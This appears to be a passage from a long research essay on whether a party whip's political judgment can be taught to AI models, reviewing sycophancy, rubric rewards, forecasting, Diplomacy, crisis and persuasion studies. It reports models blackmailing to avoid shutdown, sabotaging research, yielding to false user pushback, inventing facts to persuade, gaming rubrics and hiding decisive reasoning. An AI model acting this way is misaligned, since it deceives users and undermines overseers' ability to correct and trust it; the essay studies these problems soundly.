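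So feedback taught a political skill that copying good examples did not. The false claims seem to have been a by-product. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. But the reward covered only persuasion, so it didn't discourage errors. If developers rewarded a model only for winning votes, it might learn to promise members things the government couldn't deliver. Persuading strangers in a survey is also much easier to measure than winning back Member B, who will remember next year what the whip said.

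### What has changed since

After the April 2025 GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its checks before each release and would block a launch if testers' impressions were bad, even if the metrics were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change the model's training and the standing instructions it receives.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty would keep the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. They did not test their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires knowing which of the user's claims are false, which is feasible for a claim about the date of a treaty but not for a prime minister's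 belief that the party will hold together.

Later results are mixed. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

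TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which models at first rejected an obvious falsehood but accepted it after a few more turns. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since that study, so the problem may be smaller in current models. None of these tests measured whether a model would stand by sound tactical advice, although climate science is close to politics.

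Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their own answer than when they judged both arguments side by side. Detailed reasoning swayed the models more, even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections swayed them more than formal critiques. A prime minister who dislikes the whip's memo would therefore do better to open a new conversation, paste in the memo and the objection together, and ask which is stronger.

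### What it asks of the experts

All these methods need experts who will keep giving feedback. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study in 2025 of a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team, observed about 70 hours of its work, and interviewed the developers and experts.

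The team first wanted to record real consultations between lecturers and the university's teaching advisers, but gave up because recording would have changed the conversations and damaged the trust they depended on. It then staged a few consultations, but the transcripts took too much work to clean up. Finally, it built a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, and 18 experts typed advice to it. This produced just over 130 conversations, too few for fine-tuning, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on them. It didn't check the synthetic conversations directly before training on them.

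Feedback was harder to get than examples. The team asked experts to rate the finished chatbot's answers and justify each rating, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over, with help from another language model whose scores weren't always consistent. The developers had revised the scoring criteria with the experts in workshops, and they believed this had taught them roughly how an expert would judge. By then, the chatbot was learning from imitations of the experts' advice, and mostly non-experts were checking its answers.

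The study covered one team on one project and didn't measure how well the chatbot advised anyone. But the same obstacles would be worse in a whip's office. Its conversations are more confidential than a lecturer's, its experts have less time, and a model generating 1,000 made-up conversations with wavering members would probably fill them with its existing assumptions about politicians.

The experts also got tired. One could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat, and suggested that speaking would be easier than typing. The same expert mentioned handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take the job. Experts were willing to help partly because the project belonged to their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. A whip would have another reason to hesitate, because the opposition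 might be a customer of the same company.

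## Learning from written guidance

Rating memos tires experts, but a whip can write a handbook once and the model can use it for every vote. Oakeshott's objection to learning a craft from a book is narrower than the usual one, that nobody can do it. He called the cookery book "the stepchild, not the parent" of cooking, and wrote that it "speaks only to those who know already the kind of thing to expect". If he is right, a ten-page handbook could teach a lot to a reader who already knows something about handling politicians, but very little to other readers.

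The evidence on whether AI models are good readers in this sense comes from tutoring, medicine, web search, corporate compliance and Anthropic's efforts to make its models behave ethically, and none of it comes from politics.

### What the reader already knows

MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended antibiotics, had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug can stain their developing teeth. The program couldn't use that reason to decide when the rule should be broken. A language model can, and will usually work out that a child should get tetracycline if the child would die without it.

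The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the rule "no vehicles in the park", which still requires someone to judge what counts as a vehicle. An expert system would have needed a list, but a language model was trained on enough text about ambulances, prams and parks to make a sensible guess in most cases.

Oakeshott could reply that the model has only read more books. In Falck's summary, Oakeshott held that a correspondence course can teach only technical knowledge, and pretraining also teaches through text. But the pretraining text includes arguments, confessions and gossip as well as manuals, so the model has read about people applying rules, bending them and getting them wrong.

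What an AI already knows probably helps it more with some pages of the whip's handbook than with others. It will be well prepared for a page about how people behave once they have made up their minds, but not for one that advises checking with "the usual people". The whip may not notice the problem, because every colleague who ever read that page knew who those people were.

### The same advice in four forms

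The whip could write down the lesson of Member B's silence in several ways.

| Form | The whip's advice |
|---|---|
| Rule | Count a member as doubtful if they complained about at least four of the last five bills but haven't complained about this one. |
| Scoring criterion | Give a memo 2 points if it compares every doubtful member's behaviour with that member's habits, 1 if it does so for some of them, and 0 if it treats silence as support. |
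| Principle with a reason | Worry about members who go quiet, because people argue while they still hope to change a bill and stop once they have decided to vote against it. |
| Narrated example | B said nothing for a week before the transport bill. I nearly counted B as safe, then remembered the row over housing. I rang a friend of B's, who changed the subject, so we put the vote off. In June, B admitted to having planned to rebel. |

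A clerk could apply the rule, but it no longer reflects the whip's reason for adopting it. Under the rule, a member who complained about three of the last five bills and then fell silent counts as safe, while a member who is at home with a sick child counts as doubtful.

The scoring criterion helps a reader recognize a good memo but not write one. A model could earn both points by adding a sentence about each member's habits, even if those sentences had no effect on its recommendation.

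The principle covers the case of the sick child, because that member hasn't gone quiet out of lost hope. But it sets no threshold for how quiet is too quiet, and it depends on the whip's reason being true. If B goes quiet out of embarrassment and would still change sides for a small concession, a model that believed the whip's reason would never suggest offering one.

The story includes the near-mistake and the phone call that corrected it, which the other forms leave out. But it doesn't show that the friend's evasiveness mattered and the subject of the bill didn't. Like the nurses who spotted infections, the whip may have forgotten the false alarms.

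### Guidance that a model worked out for itself

The whip might not have to write the first draft of the guidance. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and colleagues at the University of Minnesota had a model infer guidance from what experts did. They used extracts from online maths lessons with American children in the first five grades. Each extract ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and researchers had later added the reply that an expert teacher would have given.

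Those researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned their answers into three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the extracts to GPT-4o, now an old model, and asked it to identify the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

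They then tested the guidance on GPT-4o and on 456 people who had never tutored maths. GPT-4o replied to the mistakes in 122 other extracts, and each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
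| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from expert interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the extracts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from 320 extracts | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o scored 0.246 points higher with the guidance inferred from the extracts than with the interviewed experts' guidance. The inferred guidance also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the interviewed experts' guidance did. Novices who read the inferred guidance scored slightly higher than the experts, but the difference could be due to chance.

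The inferred guidance produced clear gains only in warmth. With it, GPT-4o's replies were 0.448 points more caring than with the experts' guidance and 0.170 points more useful, though the difference in usefulness could be chance. For novices, the gap in caring shrank by 0.818 points more with the inferred guidance, with no clear difference in usefulness. About 60% of the replies from novices who read the inferred guidance opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for those who read the guidance written without the extracts.

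GPT-4o did most of the scoring. A model from another company gave broadly similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether the children learned more.

Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but the format of the guidance may explain much of them. The framework from the interviews lists strategies, such as giving a hint or explaining a concept, but not when to use each one. When the model's guidance also had to fit into three steps, its lead over the interviewed experts fell from 0.25 to 0.15 points, which could be chance, and for novices the lead disappeared.

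GPT-4o's replies scored within 0.05 points of the experts' own before it had any guidance. Either it was already as good as an expert tutor, or the scores didn't measure what makes a tutor expert. In both cases, the later improvement is hard to count as transfer.

Cho and colleagues found some evidence that the extracts mattered. Guidance inferred from only one to three extracts raised GPT-4o's replies above the novices', but the results were unstable and at or below the experts' level. With many more extracts, the results stabilized above the experts' level. Replies based on a college's tips for tutors of any subject scored about as well overall as those based on the inferred guidance, but 0.4 points lower for usefulness. Replies based on a university's tips for handling wrong answers scored 0.6 points lower for usefulness.

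With two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guidance written without any extracts worked about as well as guidance written from extracts, apparently because the models' training data already covered teaching well enough. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from guidance it had written itself, but did better with the interviewed experts' framework.

Whips have published very little advice on counting votes compared with what teachers have published on correcting children's arithmetic. A model given the whip's 400 records would probably write sound general advice about wavering politicians, most of which it could have written without the records. The whip would then have to add what is particular to this party.

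The clerk in the whip's office could also record a junior whip's recommendation beside the chief's for the same vote, just as each extract paired a novice's reply with an expert's. Comparing the two would show what the chief's extra twenty years of experience had added.

### Teaching the reasons

AI companies have a lot of experience writing guidance for models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is 20,000 words long. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses it both in training on examples and in reinforcement learning. An earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails and less on judging the situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

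*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared teaching a model what to do with teaching it the reasons. In this study of ethical conduct, Anthropic tested its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas, by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on ten thousand similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma using a temporary instruction, such as to be honest and respect human decisions. They removed the instruction before training on these responses, which reasoned more openly about ethics.

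| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The advice in the last row was least like the test. A person described a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer without having to act. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

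The model trained on the advice also did better overall on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can be risky, because it hides the behavior the test was meant to detect without fixing its cause.

In separate experiments, researchers trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. After training on a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories described difficult everyday conversations and explained why the character acted as it did.

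The researchers think that a model without relevant training treats such a dilemma as the opening of a drama and behaves like an AI in science fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which is one sign of this. A model asked to advise as a chief whip could similarly imitate fiction, where the best-known chief whip, Francis Urquhart of *House of Cards*, is a murderer. True stories from the whip's office might help correct this.

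All this supports writing the reasons into the handbook. But the ethical training mostly changed what the model did with knowledge it already had. In one blackmail test, a model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail and then decided to go ahead. It didn't need to be taught that blackmail is wrong. Teaching through the handbook is harder because the handbook has to supply knowledge the model lacks, such as what B's silence means.

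A false explanation in the handbook could also do more damage than one wrong decision in the file, because the model may apply the explanation to every member of the party.

A model can also know the guidance without acting on it. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* answered questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Similarly, a model trained on the handbook might correctly predict that the whip would postpone the vote, but still advise the prime minister to go ahead with it.

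Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, published *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The update says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

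The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carried over better than others, but they used older models and a limited set of tests, and they say they can't rule out failures those tests missed. Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out. Explaining the reasons may well be the best way to write guidance, but it could still fail in situations that nobody thought to test.

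Judging a model by how well it repeats the whip's reasons would therefore be a mistake. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written explanation may leave out what decided the answer. Developers could learn more by changing the fact a reason depends on. If the model gives the same advice about a member's silence whether that member normally complains or never does, it has learned to mention the principle but not to use it.

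### Turning guidance into a score

A rubric is a set of scoring criteria. In rubric-based training, another model scores each answer against the criteria, and developers use those scores to train the first model with reinforcement learning. The whip helps write the criteria once instead of rating thousands of memos.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into four categories. For the pensions memo, identifying the members who could change the result would be essential, and explaining how likely each was to rebel would be important. Fitting on one page would be optional, and treating silence as support would be a pitfall.

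Suppose the whip uses three criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and gives them different weights. The score is the sum of each weight multiplied by half the points:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo that misses B | Memo that notices B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares members' behaviour with their habits | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Estimates the result | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
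| **Score** | | **0.50** | **0.75** |

With equal weights, the two memos would tie at 0.67. Much of the whip's judgment is therefore in the weights, which may be as hard for the whip to choose as certainty factors were for MYCIN's experts.

Partial credit also makes hard cases easier to learn from. In a common training method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a hard case, it will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Under pass-or-fail scoring, all eight memos would get 0. A rubric could give a higher score to a memo that at least mentioned that B hadn't called.

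*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get such criteria from a small amount of expert grading. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted a model to rewrite customers' questions so that a search engine would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and had a judge model apply them. They checked that the judge agreed with the experts' grades before using it in training.

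Partial scores differed between answers in 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% for pass-or-fail scores. The model trained on partial scores found the right passages up to 6% more often than models trained on pass-or-fail scores. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions with known answers, although they present it as a method for fields without checkable answers. Part of the reward also came from checking whether the search had found the known answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that such a rubric would work for political advice.

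Evidence from medicine is closer to the whip's problem, since doctors can give several acceptable answers to the same question. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) trained three models on health questions, using either criteria written by physicians or criteria each model derived from its own reference answer. The models' criteria worked about as well as the physicians' for two of the three models. They worked better for all three than asking a judge whether an answer matched the reference, and better than fine-tuning on the reference answers.

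Breaking quality down into criteria seems to help, but it is less clear that experts have to write them. A model could probably write most of the criteria for political memos, such as considering the numbers, mentioning the risks and making a recommendation. The whip should focus on criteria the model would never produce, such as whether the memo identifies who has stopped complaining.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which combining checkable problems with open-ended ones graded by rubric did better than using either alone. A whip's office could do the same, scoring the model's forecasts against how members voted and using a rubric for the rest of the memo. This would also limit the damage if the model learned to exploit the rubric, because a fluent paragraph about B's habits wouldn't raise the score of a bad forecast.

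### A handbook that experts keep correcting

Guidance can be used before it is finished. In September 2026, Meta described an AI system that helps its compliance specialists with product reviews and learns from their corrections without retraining. Its guidance is in more than 200 text files. Some record the company's decisions on particular questions, and others, which Meta calls recipes, explain how to work through a case.

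When a specialist corrects the system, it checks whether it could have reached the right conclusion from the files it had. If so, the recipe needs changing; otherwise, a fact or a decision is missing. An earlier version tried to guess the cause from how the specialist phrased the correction, which didn't work. If the specialists disagree with each other, the system leaves the question to them.

The whip's margin note about B would go through the same check. If no file recorded that B always complains, someone should add it to one. If a file did record it but no recipe included a step for checking members' habits, the recipes need correcting. If the deputy whip thinks B is just tired, the two whips need to discuss their different readings of B.

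The system then drafts the smallest edit that would fix the problem. A separate AI agent, which doesn't know why the edit was proposed, looks for contradictions. The system reruns the original case and a set of older ones, and a specialist approves the change. MYCIN's engineers followed much the same process, but here a model does the engineers' work. The result is ordinary prose that a specialist can read in half a minute and reverse if it's wrong.

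Meta reports that after six weeks its specialists found the system's work useful almost all the time, that assessments took minutes instead of days, and that no correction had broken anything that worked before. The company is reporting on its own system and gives almost no figures. The finding about corrections means only that the system still passed its own tests.

This method suits compliance better than politics, because a company can settle many questions by deciding its position, while a party can't determine whether B will rebel by writing it in a file. Meta also turns every corrected case into a permanent test that later edits must pass. In a whip's office, a test that expected a warning whenever B went quiet would become wrong once B joined the cabinet, and the system would start rejecting correct edits. The whips would have to keep deleting old tests as their colleagues changed.

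## How AI systems perform on political tasks

Researchers have tested AI systems on forecasting, negotiation, crisis decisions and persuasion, usually without first trying to teach them an expert's judgment. Scores from tests without such teaching don't show whether judgment can be transferred. A model that does well may have learned from general text or from practice against measured results, and one that does badly might have done better if it had been taught.

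### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI systems and good human forecasters. The spring 2026 tournament compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten AI systems that had done best on a separate set of questions. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the organizers hid the professionals' forecasts so that no AI system could copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the next round. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

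| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

These scores don't show which side is better at politics, because the spring questions covered sport, space and cryptocurrencies as well as elections and geopolitics. Either side could have done better on the political questions without the average showing it. Predicting whether Member B will rebel means answering a yes-or-no question, and the AI team did somewhat worse than the professionals on those. It did better on numerical questions, but there were too few of each type to be sure of either difference.

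ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

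Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, whereas decision-makers ask about novel geopolitical situations. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but its examples, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are indeed very different from a party whip's work.

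ForecastBench scores may also partly reflect the judgment of market traders. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price, so a system that stayed close to that price would be relying on the traders. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. The Metaculus result is better evidence of independent ability because the professionals' forecasts were hidden.

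The most clearly political comparison of experts and AI has not been scored yet. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published expert and AI forecasts side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The experts answered questions about six of the events the AI systems forecast. One company's system made its forecasts on June 16, while the experts had until July 27, so any scoring will have to account for the experts having up to six more weeks of news.

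Metaculus gave 65 of its own AI forecasters practically the same instructions. Each received a summary of the news and had to write down what would happen if nothing changed, then describe how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. Metaculus also told them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This written guidance probably helped, but the forecasters' scores still differed a good deal, so much of the difference must come from the underlying models.

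The systems that win tournaments add more searching to an underlying model and combine several forecasts. In July, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cited an estimate that these additions were worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. By November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) put the specialized systems only about six months ahead. General training, current news and tuning against past results seem to explain most of the systems' ability. None of these sources describes developers teaching a system one expert's judgment.

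A whip needs conditional forecasts ("If we postpone, will B come round?") as well as ordinary ones ("Will the bill pass on Thursday?"). These tournaments mostly leave out conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

### Negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They bargain in private, then reveal their moves at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called CICERO in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games, CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

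CICERO learned partly by imitation. Meta's researchers trained its language model on about 40,000 online games, with nearly 13 million messages between players. From these it learned how players talk and what they tend to do after a given conversation. A separate planning program then searched for moves that would do well against the other players' predicted moves, with a penalty for departing from how people play. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan.

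The researchers did not rely on imitation alone because they considered it brittle. A model trained only to imitate people may learn that players usually leave Paris after someone thanks them for agreeing to leave. An opponent could then get it to move out just by thanking it, even if it had never agreed to leave. In an earlier study from 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues measured what planning adds in a version of Diplomacy without messages. Their planner predicted human moves as accurately as a purely imitative model and played substantially better.

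Practice alone failed in a different way. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a system from scratch, without human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player version its style of play didn't fit with that of players trained on human games. A legislature has its own conventions about what counts as an offer or a threat, and a model that learned only by playing against copies of itself would probably develop different ones.

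CICERO learned the conventions from human demonstrations, and planning made it a strong player. The demonstrations came from ordinary players of all skill levels, and CICERO beat most of the people it played, so it hadn't simply copied their judgment.

It also isn't clear how much of CICERO's success came from negotiation. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people. CICERO consistently outplayed its human opponents, but mainly through strategy, and it was weak at deception and persuasion. A whip with the same strengths and weaknesses would count votes well but get little out of a conversation with Member B.

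Newer systems can play Diplomacy without being trained on it. In 2025 Alexander Duffy and colleagues released software that lets general language models play the full version of the game, including the messages between players. Any skill these models show must come from their general training.

### Crisis decisions

Tests of crisis decisions have mostly measured what models tend to do, because nobody can say which decision was right. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models, all now old, with 214 national security experts. In a game, 48 teams of experts advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They made two rounds of decisions, with 21 possible actions in all. The models played the same game separately, each writing the discussion of an imaginary team.

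GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, came closest to the experts by this measure, but it was also more inclined than the other two to fire at the Chinese vessels. Counting matches treats every action as equally important, so a model can score well by agreeing with the experts on sanctions and intelligence-gathering even if it chooses actions that start a war.

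The discussions the models invented for their imaginary teams were also unconvincing, with what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". When the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the results didn't change significantly. This weakness would disqualify a model from working as a whip, whose job depends on knowing how members differ, although current models may no longer have it.

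Other tests compare the models with one another. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also often recommended milder action for countries such as China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Such tests can reveal a bias that a government would want to know about before asking a model for advice, but they can't show which recommendation would have worked.

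In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases happened because the simulation randomly made a chosen action more extreme. The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but none of the models ever chose one, even when they were losing.

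Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, which real whips make all the time, because it ended with a winner and nobody had to govern afterwards.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Thursday's vote is also a deadline, and anyone planning to use a model as an adviser could present the same bill with and without a fixed date to see whether its advice changes for no good reason.

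The models could describe their opponents well and still misjudge them. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. This is much the same mistake as counting Member B as safe because B has gone quiet.

Payne didn't train the models on past crises or on experts' advice, so their play reflects their general training and the rules of the game. The models played only each other, so their win rates don't show how any of them would do against an experienced diplomat.

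### Moving people

The best evidence that AI outperforms human experts at a political skill is for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to.

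| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, an AI system and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

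The AI systems outperformed the debaters mostly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and it correlated more closely with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones.

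The AI systems had not learned this from the debaters or the canvassers. They had general training and a short instruction to persuade by providing information. Earlier experiments had found that strategy the most effective of several by measuring how far people changed their minds, without drawing on experts' explanations.

The coaching was an attempt to transfer skill from AI to people. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters could practise against the AI system, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They could also see how far each conversation had shifted the other person's opinion. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Even with excellent demonstrations and feedback, they couldn't match the AI's speed of 294 words in a second. A model learning from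 the whip could face the reverse problem if the whip's method depends on having tea with people, which a model can't do.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also point out that politicians or experienced negotiators might have done better than the people they tested, and that everyone was talking to a stranger. Member B, by contrast, has known the whip for years and has already heard the arguments about pensions. The AI systems made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, and giving Member B that many more might well make things worse.

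### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments lasted long enough for working relationships to matter. CICERO's opponents were anonymous, and the policy conversations typically took 14 minutes. A whip who deceives a legislator will need that legislator's vote months later, so deception that wins a game of Diplomacy may do more harm than good in a parliament.

The forecasting systems work from public information, since everyone in a tournament can read the same news. The whip's advantage often comes from private information, such as the warning from B's friend. Whether a model beats the whip might therefore depend on whether it has that warning, rather than on how well it reasons or what else it has learned.

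These tests also largely leave out timing. Organizers decide when a forecasting question opens and closes, and players in the simulated crises act when prompted. In politics, people have to notice for themselves when to act. The tests also give no credit for leaving a subject alone for a month, which is often good judgment.

Whips also face more serious consequences for their mistakes than forecasters, who lose points. A whip who gives bad advice has to answer to the prime minister, and may need votes for the next bill from people who were offended by the last one. This probably makes whips more careful, but it may also make them too cautious, which is one reason to measure their judgment as well as the model's.

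### A test for the whip

A fair test of transfer has to answer two questions: whether the whip's material improves the model, and whether the improved model judges as well as the whip. Researchers could run it like this:

1. They fix the model, the file of 400 decisions, the critiques and the handbook, and allow no further changes.
2. Before each new vote, a clerk writes a note of the situation. One copy of the model advises with the whip's material and another without it. Both give the chance that each doubtful member will rebel, and recommend going ahead or postponing.
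3. The whip does the same, working from the note but also recording any private information that affected the answer.
4. The researchers seal all the answers until after the vote, so that the model's advice can't influence the result.
5. Former whips from several parties rate the memos without knowing who wrote them, judging only how well the advice serves the government's aim of passing the bill.
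6. Once the members have voted, the researchers score the forecasts.

The new votes must take place after the model's training ends, because otherwise its training data may include the results. Telling the model to ignore the results isn't enough. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models told to "pretend not to know" past outcomes don't reliably do so.

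A third copy of the model should receive a file and handbook from another party's whip. If that copy improves just as much, the benefit came mostly from general advice about wavering politicians, not from this particular whip. The researchers should also put all the memos into one format, because a rater who recognizes the whip's favourite phrases is no longer rating blind.

Ratings and vote counts compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the government postpones a vote, there is no count, so only the raters can assess the advice. But raters can share a mistaken belief, or prefer a memo merely because it sounds like a whip wrote it, and the members' votes will reveal those errors.

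How many cases would this take? Suppose the model is right about 70% of the time without the material and 80% with it. Because both copies advise on the same cases, only the cases where exactly one of them is right reveal a difference. The number of cases needed is roughly:

n = 7.84 × d ÷ g²

Here g is the gap in accuracy, 0.10, and d is the share of cases where exactly one copy is right. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. If d is 0.3, the test requires 7.84 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 235 cases. If the copies agree more and d is 0.2, it requires about 157. If their mistakes are unrelated, d is 0.38 and the test requires about 298.

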